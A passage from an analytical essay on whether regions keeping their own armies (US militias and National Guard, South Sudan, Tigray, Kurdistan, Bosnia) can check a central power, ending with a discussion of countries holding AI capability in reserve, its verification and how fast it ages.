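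The suppression of the Whiskey Rebellion shows how much the federal government depended on state militias. In 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a tax on spirits, President Washington had only a small regular army, so he marched against them with nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The governors cooperated, but if enough of them had refused, he could hardly have enforced the tax. The states thus had forces of their own and could also block federal action by withholding them, without having to fight.

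In early 1801 the militias may have helped protect an election. Congress was deadlocked between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr, and Jefferson's supporters feared that their opponents would install somebody else as president. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared their militias. Jefferson claimed that the threat of armed resistance had stopped a usurpation, though private bargaining also helped end the deadlock. This is perhaps the closest the militias came to acting as the check Madison had promised, and it needed several states on the same side.

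Deudney accepts that the union depended partly on the conditions of its time and place. One of these was presumably the protection of the Atlantic. A country with powerful neighbours could not have relied for so long on so few regular soldiers, and its central government would have had good reason to build the army the states feared.

### The New England refusals

When the United States went to war with Britain in 1812, President Madison wanted to use the state militias, but the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused. They opposed the war and argued that a governor could decide for himself whether there was an invasion or some other constitutional ground for calling out the militia.

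By the autumn of 1814 British forces had occupied eastern Maine, then part of Massachusetts. Massachusetts and Connecticut still would not put their militias under federal officers, and Massachusetts voted to raise a state army of 10,000 men. New England delegates met at Hartford in December. Some politicians in the region had talked of secession, but the convention asked for constitutional amendments and for permission to spend federal taxes on local defence. The delegates looked ridiculous when news of peace arrived soon afterwards.

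The refusals show that the states had real power to disable federal action, since Madison did not try to seize the militias. But the federal government refused for years to repay Massachusetts for its militia costs, and in 1827 the Supreme Court ruled that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. The refusals also harmed other people. The governors thought they were resisting an unjust war, but they withheld help from a union under attack, and the people of eastern Maine lived under British occupation until the war ended.

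### South Carolina, 1832 and 1833

In November 1832 a convention in South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within the state from the following February, and threatened secession if the government used force to collect them. The governor began to raise volunteers and soon had about 25,000, while the whole United States Army had little more than 6,000 men.

President Andrew Jackson strengthened the forts at Charleston and boasted that he could have 50,000 men in South Carolina within forty days. Most would have had to come from other states. No other southern state backed South Carolina's measure against the tariffs, and thousands of South Carolinians organised in support of the union. In March 1833 Congress authorised Jackson to use force and also agreed to lower the tariffs gradually. South Carolina then withdrew its measure.

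A state that could not have won a war thus obtained a better tariff. Hirschman's point that exit strengthens voice fits the case fairly well, although many members of Congress wanted lower duties anyway. In Federalist 46, Madison had counted on the militias of the other states to help a threatened state, but Jackson expected them to help him subdue it, which reversed the odds.

### Secession and war

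Seven southern states seceded between December 1860 and February 1861, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to stop the spread of slavery. The regular army had about 16,000 men, most of them scattered across the West. Madison's limit of one soldier for every hundred people would have allowed 310,000 in a country of 31 million. State troops seized federal forts and arsenals in the South, sometimes before their states had voted to leave, and acquired well over 100,000 muskets and rifles.

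As in Croatia in 1991, the central government had stored its weapons where rebellious members could take them. The War Department had moved 115,000 firearms from northern to southern arsenals in the year before the election.

After South Carolina's forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called on the states for 75,000 militiamen. Six governors refused, and four of their states then seceded. But the northern governors sent more men than he asked for, so the militia system that had allowed the South to organise also gave the federal government its first large army.

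The states' retained forces made secession possible, but they explain less of why the war lasted four years. The Confederacy had a huge territory and about nine million people, whom it could tax, conscript or force to work. It imported rifles from Europe and made its own with machinery captured at Harpers Ferry. About 700,000 people died. Each side had thought the other might give way, and the balance of arms deterred neither. In the coercion model's terms, Lincoln valued keeping the southern states so highly that even enormous losses did not make him stop.

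The war also showed that a central government with railways, factories and public support could raise a far larger army than the maximum Madison had assumed in his calculation. By 1865 the Union army had about a million men from a loyal population of some 22 million, or between 4 and 5 percent.

### Whose freedom did the militias protect?

State governments that kept arms against the federal government also kept them against the roughly four million people enslaved in the United States in 1860. In much of the South the militia overlapped with the patrols that hunted runaways. Patrick Henry openly linked the militia to slavery in 1788, when he warned that under the new Constitution a state might be unable to put down a slave revolt without Congress's help. For enslaved people, a militia strong enough to keep out the federal government could only make things worse.

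The objection that weapons can protect abusive governments is very strong here, because the states that carried the right of resistance furthest did so to preserve slavery.

However, a federal monopoly of force would not have freed any slaves in 1850. Federal troops had helped against Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831. In 1854 they escorted Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery, through Boston to the ship that took him back, while Massachusetts militiamen lined the route. In March 1861 Lincoln still promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. The central government's intentions mattered as much as its strength, and the war changed both. If the southern states had been unable to fight, slavery might well have lasted longer than it did.

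### How the states lost control of the militia

Mason was partly right about neglect. A 1792 law required militiamen to supply their own muskets but provided no effective way to enforce this. By the 1840s the compulsory musters had largely died out, and volunteer companies took their place. These later became the National Guard.

Congress then rebuilt the militia with federal money. The Militia Act of 1903 offered weapons and funds to Guard units that met the army's standards and accepted its inspections. The National Defense Act of 1916 added federal pay for training, a federal oath and federal qualifications for officers. States still appointed the officers, but the federal government paid only those it recognised. Since 1933 every new member has enlisted in both the state's Guard and a reserve of the United States Army. The president can therefore order Guard members into federal service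 at short notice, which removes them from their governor's command.

Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota challenged this arrangement in the 1980s, when he objected to sending his Guard to train in Central America. Congress had passed a law barring governors from withholding consent to training abroad over its location or purpose. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned that Guard members on federal duty serve as part of the army, so the states' constitutional power to train the militia does not apply. States may still maintain defence forces separate from the Guard. About twenty do, but these forces are mostly small and spend much of their time on disaster relief.

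The states gave up their independence gradually, mostly in return for federal money. Money has also helped the federal government in other disputes, since a government that can withdraw a large part of a state's budget seldom needs to threaten it with soldiers. The commentary *Federalist No. 46*, on the legal scholar David Kopel's website, notes that presidents sent troops to a few places to enforce school desegregation, but that formal southern resistance ended when Congress cut off federal education money in 1964.

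The gap in weapons completed the change. A militiaman's musket in 1790 was much like a soldier's. Today's Guard flies fighter jets and drives tanks, but the federal government owns them and controls the supply of parts and ammunition. The armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, which is still well below Madison's limit of one percent of the population but about three times the Guard's 430,000.

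### The Guard in court, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Trump took control of California's National Guard against the wishes of Governor Gavin Newsom. He sent thousands of troops to Los Angeles after protests there against immigration raids (GBH, 2025). According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court lets Trump keep control of National Guard troops*, no president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965. That year Lyndon Johnson used the same federal power over Alabama's Guard to protect civil rights marchers whom the state government would not protect.

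Trump relied on a statute that applies when there is an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is unable "with the regular forces" to execute federal law. A district judge found the takeover illegal, but an appeals panel suspended his order within days. In a later statement in *Newsom v. Trump*, a judge complained that the panel had mostly deferred to the president's own view of whether he was acting legally.

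In October Trump also took control of 300 members of the Illinois Guard and sent federalised Texas troops to Chicago. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to let that deployment go ahead (*Trump v. Illinois*, 2025). The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the professional military, which federal law generally forbids to act as police. On that reading, a president could call up the Guard under this provision only if he had legal authority to use the army for law enforcement and could not do the job with it. The order was preliminary and left open how far courts may question a president's judgement that the conditions exist.

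On 31 December Trump announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. The same day an appeals court told the administration to give California back its troops, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump must relinquish California National Guard to Newsom, appeals court rules*. On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel issued a fuller ruling that upheld the original injunction. The court had refused to let the Justice Department drop its appeal (Moore 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*). The decision had little immediate effect, but it gives presidents only limited deference and defines "rebellion" narrowly (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

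The governors won these cases by going to court. None ordered the Guard to resist, and its members followed their federal orders. The president could also use one state's troops in another. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* reports that some California Guard members went to Oregon after a judge blocked the use of Oregon's own Guard. Martin had feared something similar in Maryland, while Madison and Hamilton had expected the states to help one another.

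Places without a governor willing to object have had less success. Washington, D.C., is not a state, and its Guard answers to the president. A judge ruled in November 2025 that the deployment there was illegal, but an appeals court let it continue, and the government has extended it until January 2029, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). When appeals judges asked at a hearing in October 2026 whether the president's power had any limits, the government's lawyer suggested that he could call out the Guard only to help the civil authorities, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

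State control of the National Guard could not protect Memphis from its own state government. Tennessee's governor ordered the Guard deployment there himself, and local leaders had to sue him. Miguel (2026) reports in *Corte estatal revisará demanda sobre presencia de la Guardia Nacional en Memphis* that a Nashville judge ruled in their favour and that the state appealed.

A president who loses control of the Guard in court may still have other forces. According to Just Security, the two remaining options are to invoke the Insurrection Act or to claim an inherent constitutional power to send active-duty troops, but the Supreme Court's reasoning creates serious obstacles to both. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case on narrower grounds, warned that the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more often. Governors have never had a share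 in commanding those forces.

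## What happened in other unions that had more than one army?

Yugoslavia and the United States are well known because they broke up in war, so they are a poor sample of unions with more than one army. Sudan, Ethiopia, Iraq and Bosnia have also had regional forces that the central government did not fully command. Large statistical studies cover many more cases but seldom measure regional armies directly.

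### South Sudan

The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), a southern rebel force, had fought the government in Khartoum for two decades when the two sides agreed to the *Framework Agreement on Security Arrangements During the Interim Period*, reproduced by Sudan Tribune. The SPLA and the national army would stay separate until the South voted on independence, and would merge only if it chose unity. In the meantime they would form some joint units, which were to become the core of a future national army if the South stayed. The peace agreement of January 2005 kept these terms. Even the joint units were easy to undo, because a clause reproduced by PA-X, a database of peace agreements, sent each half back to its own side if the South seceded.

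The South therefore had a right to leave and an army to defend it. In January 2011 nearly 99 percent of voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a state that July. The SPLA presumably made it risky for Khartoum to cancel the vote, but Khartoum had other reasons to let it go ahead. The United States and several African governments had helped broker the agreement and wanted both sides to keep it. The South's oil could reach the sea only through northern pipelines, so Khartoum could also expect some income from it after the split.

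The SPLA did not protect southerners from one another. It had fought Nuer-led forces allied with Khartoum during the long war, as Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016) recounts, and later absorbed many of them. In December 2013 the enlarged army split, largely along ethnic lines, and the civil war that followed may have led to nearly 400,000 deaths.

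### Ethiopia

Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives each of the country's peoples an unconditional right to secede. Two-thirds of a people's legislative council must first ask to leave, and the federal government must then organise a referendum within three years. A people therefore needs the cooperation of the government it wants to leave, and none has used the right.

The constitution also lets regions run their own police. According to ACLED's *EPO Weekly* (2023), the Somali region set up the first "special police" in 2008 to fight insurgents, and observers have since implicated the force in killings of civilians. Other regions then set up their own special police. Tigray's forces were especially strong, partly because its ruling party had dominated the federal government until 2018 and had many experienced officers.

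In September 2020 Tigray held a regional election in defiance of Ethiopia's federal government, which had postponed voting. War began in November, when Tigrayan forces attacked federal army bases in the region. They recaptured most of Tigray in 2021 and advanced towards the capital, but the federal army, which also had Eritrean troops and Amhara regional forces on its side, drove them back with the help of drones. A timeline by the International Crisis Group (2023) records that Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm in November 2022 and handed over heavy weapons early the next year. The African Union's mediator, Olusegun Obasanjo, said that as many as 600,000 people had died. Tigray's forces had made the region very hard to subdue, but its leaders had not declared independence, and the war was partly about who would hold power in Ethiopia as a whole.

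On 6 April 2023 Ethiopia's federal government decided to dissolve every region's special forces into the army or the police, according to the Wilson Center's *Dismantling the Regional Special Forces in Ethiopia*. The government said it wanted a strong central army. The Addis Standard reported that critics in Amhara suspected a plan to disarm their region so that Tigray could recover land Amhara forces had occupied. The Somali region's cabinet voted unanimously to comply. Nine days after the announcement, the army chief said the process was complete, according to AFP's *Ethiopia says dismantling of "special forces" complete* (2023).

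But ACLED found that many Amhara officers had deserted to Fano, a militia that had fought on the federal side against Tigray. By August the fighting was so intense that the government declared a state of emergency (DW's *Ethiopia declares state of emergency amid Amhara clashes*). As in Slovenia in 1990, an attempt to disarm a region strengthened the resistance, although Fano was not fighting to secede.

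### Iraqi Kurdistan

Iraq's 2005 constitution lets regions keep their own guards, which gave the Kurdish forces, the peshmerga, a legal basis, but it contains no right to secede. When the Iraqi army collapsed under attack from the Islamic State in June 2014, the peshmerga took over Kirkuk, an oil city outside the Kurdish region's official boundary. The Kurds began exporting oil and Baghdad cut off their share of the federal budget, according to the University of Birmingham's *A Beginner's Guide*.

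Iraq's Kurdistan Region held a referendum on independence on 25 September 2017, and about 93 percent voted in favour. Klain and Hintz's *A Series of Miscalculations* describes nearly universal opposition from the region's neighbours. Iraqi troops and Iran-backed militias began to gather south of Kirkuk on 13 October and took the city on 16 October. By the next day, the peshmerga had withdrawn from disputed areas across northern Iraq (Kassim and Cafarella 2017). The Kurds had held some of this land since 2003.

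The peshmerga answered to two rival parties, the Kurdistan Democratic Party and the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK). The Lowy Institute blames this division for the defeat, and cites reports that the PUK ordered its troops to stand down after a deal with Baghdad and Iran. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *After Kirkuk* adds that the balance of power was against the Kurds and that their political class was not ready for independence. The division explains the speed of the collapse better, since a weaker army can still inflict losses on an attacker trying to take a city. In the coercion model's terms, the peshmerga imposed almost no cost in Kirkuk because an important part of them would not fight.

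The region did keep its autonomy and its troops, some of whom fought the Iraqi army closer to the old boundary. The peshmerga may therefore have been able to protect an arrangement Baghdad already accepted, though not a new claim. But according to the International Crisis Group, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi had said he aimed to recover the oil fields and bases lost in 2014, so he may never have intended to go further.

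### Bosnia

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended Bosnia's war by dividing the country into two "entities": Serb-dominated Republika Srpska and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. Each could keep its own army but had no right to secede. But IWPR's *Bosnian Serbs Surrender Their Own Army* explains that the war had left three armies with no common command, because the Bosniak and Croat forces united only later, under strong foreign pressure.

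A scandal then weakened the case for separate armies. In 2002 American officials exposed a firm in Republika Srpska that had been helping Iraq maintain its military aircraft, in breach of a UN embargo. Reformers first placed the entity armies under a single chain of command but left recruitment, training and equipment to the entities (NATO, 2004). On 30 August 2005 more than two-thirds of Republika Srpska's assembly voted for changes that abolished its army and defence ministry (*Overcoming the Failings of Dayton*). A joint force of 12,000 replaced the army at the start of 2006 (Zimonjic, 2006, *At Least the Army Unites*). Foreign peacekeepers and the prospect of closer ties with NATO made the change less risky for Serbs than disarming alone would have been.

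Milorad Dodik, long the dominant politician in Republika Srpska, threatened in 2021 to rebuild its army. Its assembly voted that December to start withdrawing from the joint force, but his government postponed the plan the following year. In March 2025, soon after a court convicted him of defying the international official who oversees the peace, his allies drafted a constitution that provided for an army and a right to self-determination. The European peacekeeping force brought in reinforcements. By October Dodik had lost the presidency and the assembly had repealed several separatist laws.

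Republika Srpska would not have to build a new army from nothing, because most of the joint army's infantry battalions still consist mainly of one ethnic group. But the weapons belong to the central state, and building the army would take months, and the peacekeepers would see it happening. The merger therefore gives others much more time to respond to an attempt to leave, although it did not end the wish to do so.

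| Region | Forces it kept | Right to leave | Outcome | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | A separate army until the referendum | Yes | Independence in 2011, civil war from 2013 | Foreign brokers, oil pipelines through the north |
| Tigray | Special forces and militia | Yes, but the centre organises the vote | War from 2020 to 2022, then an agreement to disarm | Eritrean troops, drones, a struggle over federal power |
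| Iraqi Kurdistan | Peshmerga under two parties | No | Lost Kirkuk in 2017, kept its autonomy | A divided leadership, hostile neighbours |
| Republika Srpska | Its own army until 2006 | No | Army merged, entity still in Bosnia | Peacekeepers, ties with NATO |

Of the four, only South Sudan had both an army that would fight and a vote on leaving that the central government had agreed to hold. It was also the only one to leave, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of the army from that of the agreement or its foreign backers.

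### Shorter and bloodier wars

Regan and Wallensteen (2013), in *Federal Institutions, Declarations of Independence and Civil War*, argue that federal systems tend to have shorter but bloodier civil wars. A federation's units often have their own militias, taxes and infrastructure, so they can fight something like a conventional war from the start. Guerrillas usually have to avoid large battles, so their wars are slower. Wallensteen told Fallon that "you can get a very bad war quickly because both sides are armed" (*Researchers Examine Role of Federalism in War-Making or Peace-Making*).

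The argument came from the American and Yugoslav cases and was then tested on civil wars of the twentieth century. Yugoslavia's wars were also in that century, so the test is not entirely independent of the original cases. The later war in Tigray fits the argument well, and it killed perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in two years.

Regan and Wallensteen also think that a declaration of independence is a believable signal when the region has its own army, and that the centre should respond by negotiating. Iraqi Kurdistan shows that such a signal can mislead. The region had not formally declared independence in 2017, but its leaders called the independence vote with a large army behind them. Much of that army then withdrew almost without a fight.

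### When the centre takes autonomy back

A region's army is often part of its wider autonomy, and there are better data on autonomy than on regional armies. Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, use a list of 464 movements for self-rule or independence in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. Two-thirds of these never turned violent. They could match 289 of the movements with data on whether the movement's ethnic group had a share in national government.

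A group without a separatist movement had about a 0.8 percent chance of starting a peaceful one in a given year. If it had lost autonomy within the previous two years, the chance was about 7 percent. Where a peaceful movement already existed, a recent loss of autonomy raised the yearly chance of separatist violence from about 2 percent to 12 percent.

The estimate for violence is based on only 14 outbreaks in 69 observations, and eight of the 14 were in conflicts that had been violent before. For first outbreaks, the increase was about 3 percentage points, but it was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for fixed differences between countries. Germann and Sambanis do not claim to have shown causation. A government may revoke autonomy because it already expects a rebellion, which might have happened anyway.

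Older losses of autonomy also made new claims more likely, at 1.3 percent a year compared with 0.4 percent, but had no clear link with violence, so the danger may fade with time. This suggests that letting members keep forces and then demanding them back would be particularly risky for a global authority.

### Merging armies after a war

Bussmann found that, among 77 societies that had been through civil war, war was more likely to return where rebel forces stayed separate. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) studied 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out those terms completely, so a half-finished division of forces may be worse than a complete one.

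Ronald Krebs and Roy Licklider, in *United They Fall*, doubt that merging armies does much to cause peace. They think that parties who merge their forces deeply usually had good political relations already, and that failed mergers reflect prior distrust. According to the Belfer Center, nearly 40 percent of settlements for the 128 civil wars between 1945 and 2006 called for some military integration, but the eleven cases in the study give little evidence that it helps peace last.

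Whether war returned is also an incomplete measure for a member worried about tyranny. A disarmed region may be peaceful because it has no grievance or because it can no longer resist.

### Do violent movements win independence?

A dataset by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan includes 45 campaigns for secession. Only four succeeded, all of them violent. In *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Griffiths and Wasser assembled a larger set of 315 secessionist movements between 1900 and 2006. In a draft of the article, they counted a movement as violent if fighting killed at least 25 people. All 58 movements with a recognised right to decolonisation won independence, 53 of them without violence. Among movements in territory adjoining the rest of the state, 22 percent of the peaceful ones and 14 percent of the violent ones succeeded.

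However, 14 of the peaceful successes were Soviet republics, which left a collapsing state in 1991. Without these and four movements in two-part states such as Czechoslovakia, the peaceful success rate falls to 3 in 74, or 4 percent, while the violent rate stays at 15 in 111, or about 14 percent. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the Soviet collapse is counted. In democracies, only two of 59 attempts succeeded by either method, those of Ireland and Montenegro.

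In the version published in 2019, Griffiths and Wasser find no evidence that violence helps, and no movement against an adjoining state that won sovereignty without using institutional methods, such as legislation or a referendum. These findings support a legal right of exit more clearly than they count against retained forces, because if a region's army is strong enough to deter the centre, the region leaves without a war and its exit appears in the data as a peaceful success.

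### Regions that arm because they expect a fight

Regions that expect the centre to resist their leaving have the strongest reason to arm, and they would find it harder to leave than other regions even if arms helped them.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison of armed and unarmed regions can be. Suppose 100 regions face a centre willing to let them go and 100 face one determined to keep them. Arms raise a region's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 60 to 70 percent in the first and from 5 to 15 percent in the second. But only 10 regions in the first group arm, compared with 80 in the second. Of the 90 armed regions, 19 leave, or 21 percent. Of the 110 unarmed regions, 55 leave, or 50 percent. The comparison would suggest that arms more than halve a region's chance of leaving, even though they raise it in both groups.

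The bias can also run the other way. The SPLA kept its forces in 2005 because Khartoum had failed to defeat it, so those forces partly reflected strength the South already had. A study that compared such regions with weaker ones would wrongly credit the peace terms for that strength. Researchers can adjust for wealth, terrain and population, but they have no good measure of how badly a central government wants to keep a region or how hard the region would fight.

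Comparing the same region at two times removes some of these differences. Southern Sudan first won autonomy in a 1972 agreement that ended an earlier war. Under that agreement, the national army absorbed about 6,000 southern rebels instead of leaving them under their own command. In 1983 southern soldiers mutinied, and a few weeks later President Jaafar Nimeiri abolished the region's autonomy by decree. The mutineers became the core of the SPLA. Under the 2005 agreement the South kept its own army, and this time the government in Khartoum let it vote and leave.

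The comparison favours retained capability, but the second agreement also had much stronger foreign backing. Southerners obtained that agreement only after a war in which about two million people died.

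## Can a country hold AI capability in reserve?

A regional army can wait years for a referendum, because rifles and training lose their value slowly. An enrichment plant can keep a state close to a bomb for decades. AI capability may not stay useful for as long.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) make the most direct proposal for such a reserve, which they call "AI latency", in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*. A few American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest AI systems, known as frontier models. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to compete with these companies, but will have no fallback when the supply stops if it only buys their products. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, much as Japan could build a nuclear bomb.

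### Five elements and a trigger

They do not expect all European countries to agree, so a smaller coalition would start. Each member would need its own centre of expertise, such as the AI company Mistral in France.

The first element is a flagship programme to adapt open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Engineers would train these models further on chosen data, or distil them, which means training another model to imitate them. The second element is shared datasets and computing centres on the coalition's territory, so that it could also train a model from scratch. The third is a pool of people who know every stage of the work. The fourth is for governments to practise switching between AI suppliers, so that a ministry could replace a model in an emergency.

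The fifth is an advance agreement on which crises would activate the reserve, such as a sudden export ban or a loss of online access that affects critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. If such a crisis occurred, the coalition would expand its programmes and perhaps build a full general-purpose model.

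Agreeing on the trigger may be harder than building the computing centres. Even NATO's mutual defence article lets each ally decide what help to give, and a government that depended heavily on American trade would have a reason to call any disruption temporary.

### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2026, a month after the proposal appeared, the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and the government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled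 both models for everyone. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

Nobody could have trained a replacement from scratch in those 19 days, but users could have switched to Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, which were still available. The fourth element of AI latency would therefore have helped most, and only a longer or wider ban would have tested the others.

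The United States had tried broader controls. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a January 2025 framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect. According to Brookings, Washington also began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025 and later reversed the decision.

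Companies restrict access too. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that no model released publicly in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe late, but that developers offered several specialised models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulations do.

Chinese open-weight models are an obvious fallback, but China may restrict those as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. In July the authorities had also discussed limiting foreign access to the most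 advanced Chinese models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. A country could therefore keep the Chinese models it has already downloaded but could not count on getting later ones.

A country that keeps Chinese open models as a fallback might also face pressure from the United States. According to a University of Surrey press release, the United States has reportedly considered restricting these models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their access to the fallback.

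### How far have national programmes got?

The June cut-off led many European politicians to demand AI of their own. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Mistral was Europe's only serious contender at the frontier, and its models lagged behind the American ones. Earlier that month the European Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The wider package called for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not decided who would pay.

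Ward-Jackson and McBride cite Singapore's SEA-LION as an example of a successful programme. It adapts American and Chinese models to produce capable ones below the frontier. Singapore therefore has the first element of latency but still relies on foreign developers for the models it adapts. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control how and where they run AI, but very few can train models at the leaders' pace.

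Advisers disagree about whether this is enough. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, favours national models somewhat below the frontier, combined with import deals with several suppliers. In a podcast summary, Tom Reed would also bargain first, but he calls an allied frontier project costing about $500 billion the only true hedge if bargaining fails. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might offer prospective members separate deals to stop such a coalition from forming.

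Europe has faced a similar choice with satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and that Europe built its own system, Galileo. Galileo runs all the time, so Europe would not have to activate it in an emergency. But a navigation satellite stays useful for years after launch, while a country that wanted an AI capability that was always ready in the same way would have to keep training new models.

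### Leaving an authority instead of losing a supplier

The proposal is meant to protect Europe if a supplier's government cuts off AI exports. That government would not be claiming to rule Europe, and it might not mind much if Europe built a substitute. A global authority seeking a monopoly of force would object to the substitute itself. It would probably forbid companies to publish the weights of powerful models, leaving the flagship programme only old models to adapt, and it could also stop deliveries of new chips.

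The two cases would also require different levels of capability. If Europe lost a supplier, it would need a model good enough to keep its hospitals and tax offices running, but a member leaving an authority might need one that could protect its networks against the best AI in the world.

The agreed trigger would be a weakness if the authority mistreated only one member, because that member would need the others' consent to activate the shared reserve, and some of them might side with the authority. A rule like the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the departing state judge whether withdrawal is justified, would serve that member better.

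### Chips, weights and people

A state with nuclear latency relies mainly on a plant for making fissile material. An AI reserve needs chips, electricity, model weights, data and skilled people, and some of these are much easier to hide or replace than others.

A model's weights are easy to copy. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. A member could keep copies in ten places and recover the model from any one that survived an attack, whereas a state that loses its enriched uranium has to enrich more. However, the authority could also steal a copy and study the model's weaknesses before any dispute began.

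Chips cannot be copied, and the data centres that train leading models use as much electricity as a town. A large AI reserve is therefore hard to hide and, like an enrichment plant, easy to bomb or disconnect. Inspectors could count the chips, but could not tell from the count what a government planned to run on them next year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that as chips and training methods improve, inspectors must watch ever smaller amounts of computing power to detect the training of a model to a given level of capability. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of material a bomb needs hardly changes.

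Activating AI capability held in reserve could take anywhere from hours to many months. A country with the weights, enough running chips and practised staff could switch to a stored model within a day or so. That capability would hardly be latent, since the country would only have to turn it on. Adapting a model to new tasks might take weeks, and training a large one from scratch would take months. Strictly speaking, then, AI latency concerns models the country has not yet made, which take about as long to build as a nuclear bomb.

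### How fast would the reserve age?

A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, but the usefulness of an AI reserve depends much more on what everyone else has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one scale by combining their results on 38 tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year.

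Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from better training methods. In their model,

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's score, *F* is the computing power used to train it, *k* measures how much extra computing power helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. They put *k* at 0.168 and the yearly rise in *b* at about 0.3. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.3/0.168), or about six, each year. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates from different families of models ranging from 1 to 50.

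Suppose a country's chips would need 360 days to train a model as good as today's best. At the central estimate, the same chips would need 60 days a year from now and 10 days two years from now. The country's breakout time to today's level would shrink even if it bought no more chips, which is a problem for an authority that considers today's level dangerous.

The same reserve would still fall further behind the frontier. With fixed computing power, better methods would add 0.3 points a year to its models' scores, while the best models would gain 0.55. If the country started six months behind, the gap would be 0.275 points. Two years later it would be 0.775 points, or about 17 months of frontier progress. Ho and colleagues offer a rough conversion from scores to the length of tasks a model can do. It implies that the best models could at first handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the reserve's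 models could, and 17 times as long after two years.

To stay six months behind, the country would have to make up the missing 0.25 points a year with more computing power, multiplying it by e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.4, every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a given sum buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so spending would still have to grow about 3.4-fold annually. After three years it would be nearly 40 times the original amount. The annual growth is close to the upper end of the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for the rising cost of frontier models, a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

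Progress has probably sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that the figure was 1.4 times when models from other companies were included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

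If the whole frontier moved at twice the old rate while the reserve still gained 0.3 points a year, the lag would grow by almost nine months a year instead of five and a half. It might grow faster still. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that training methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and thinks the acceleration could compound.

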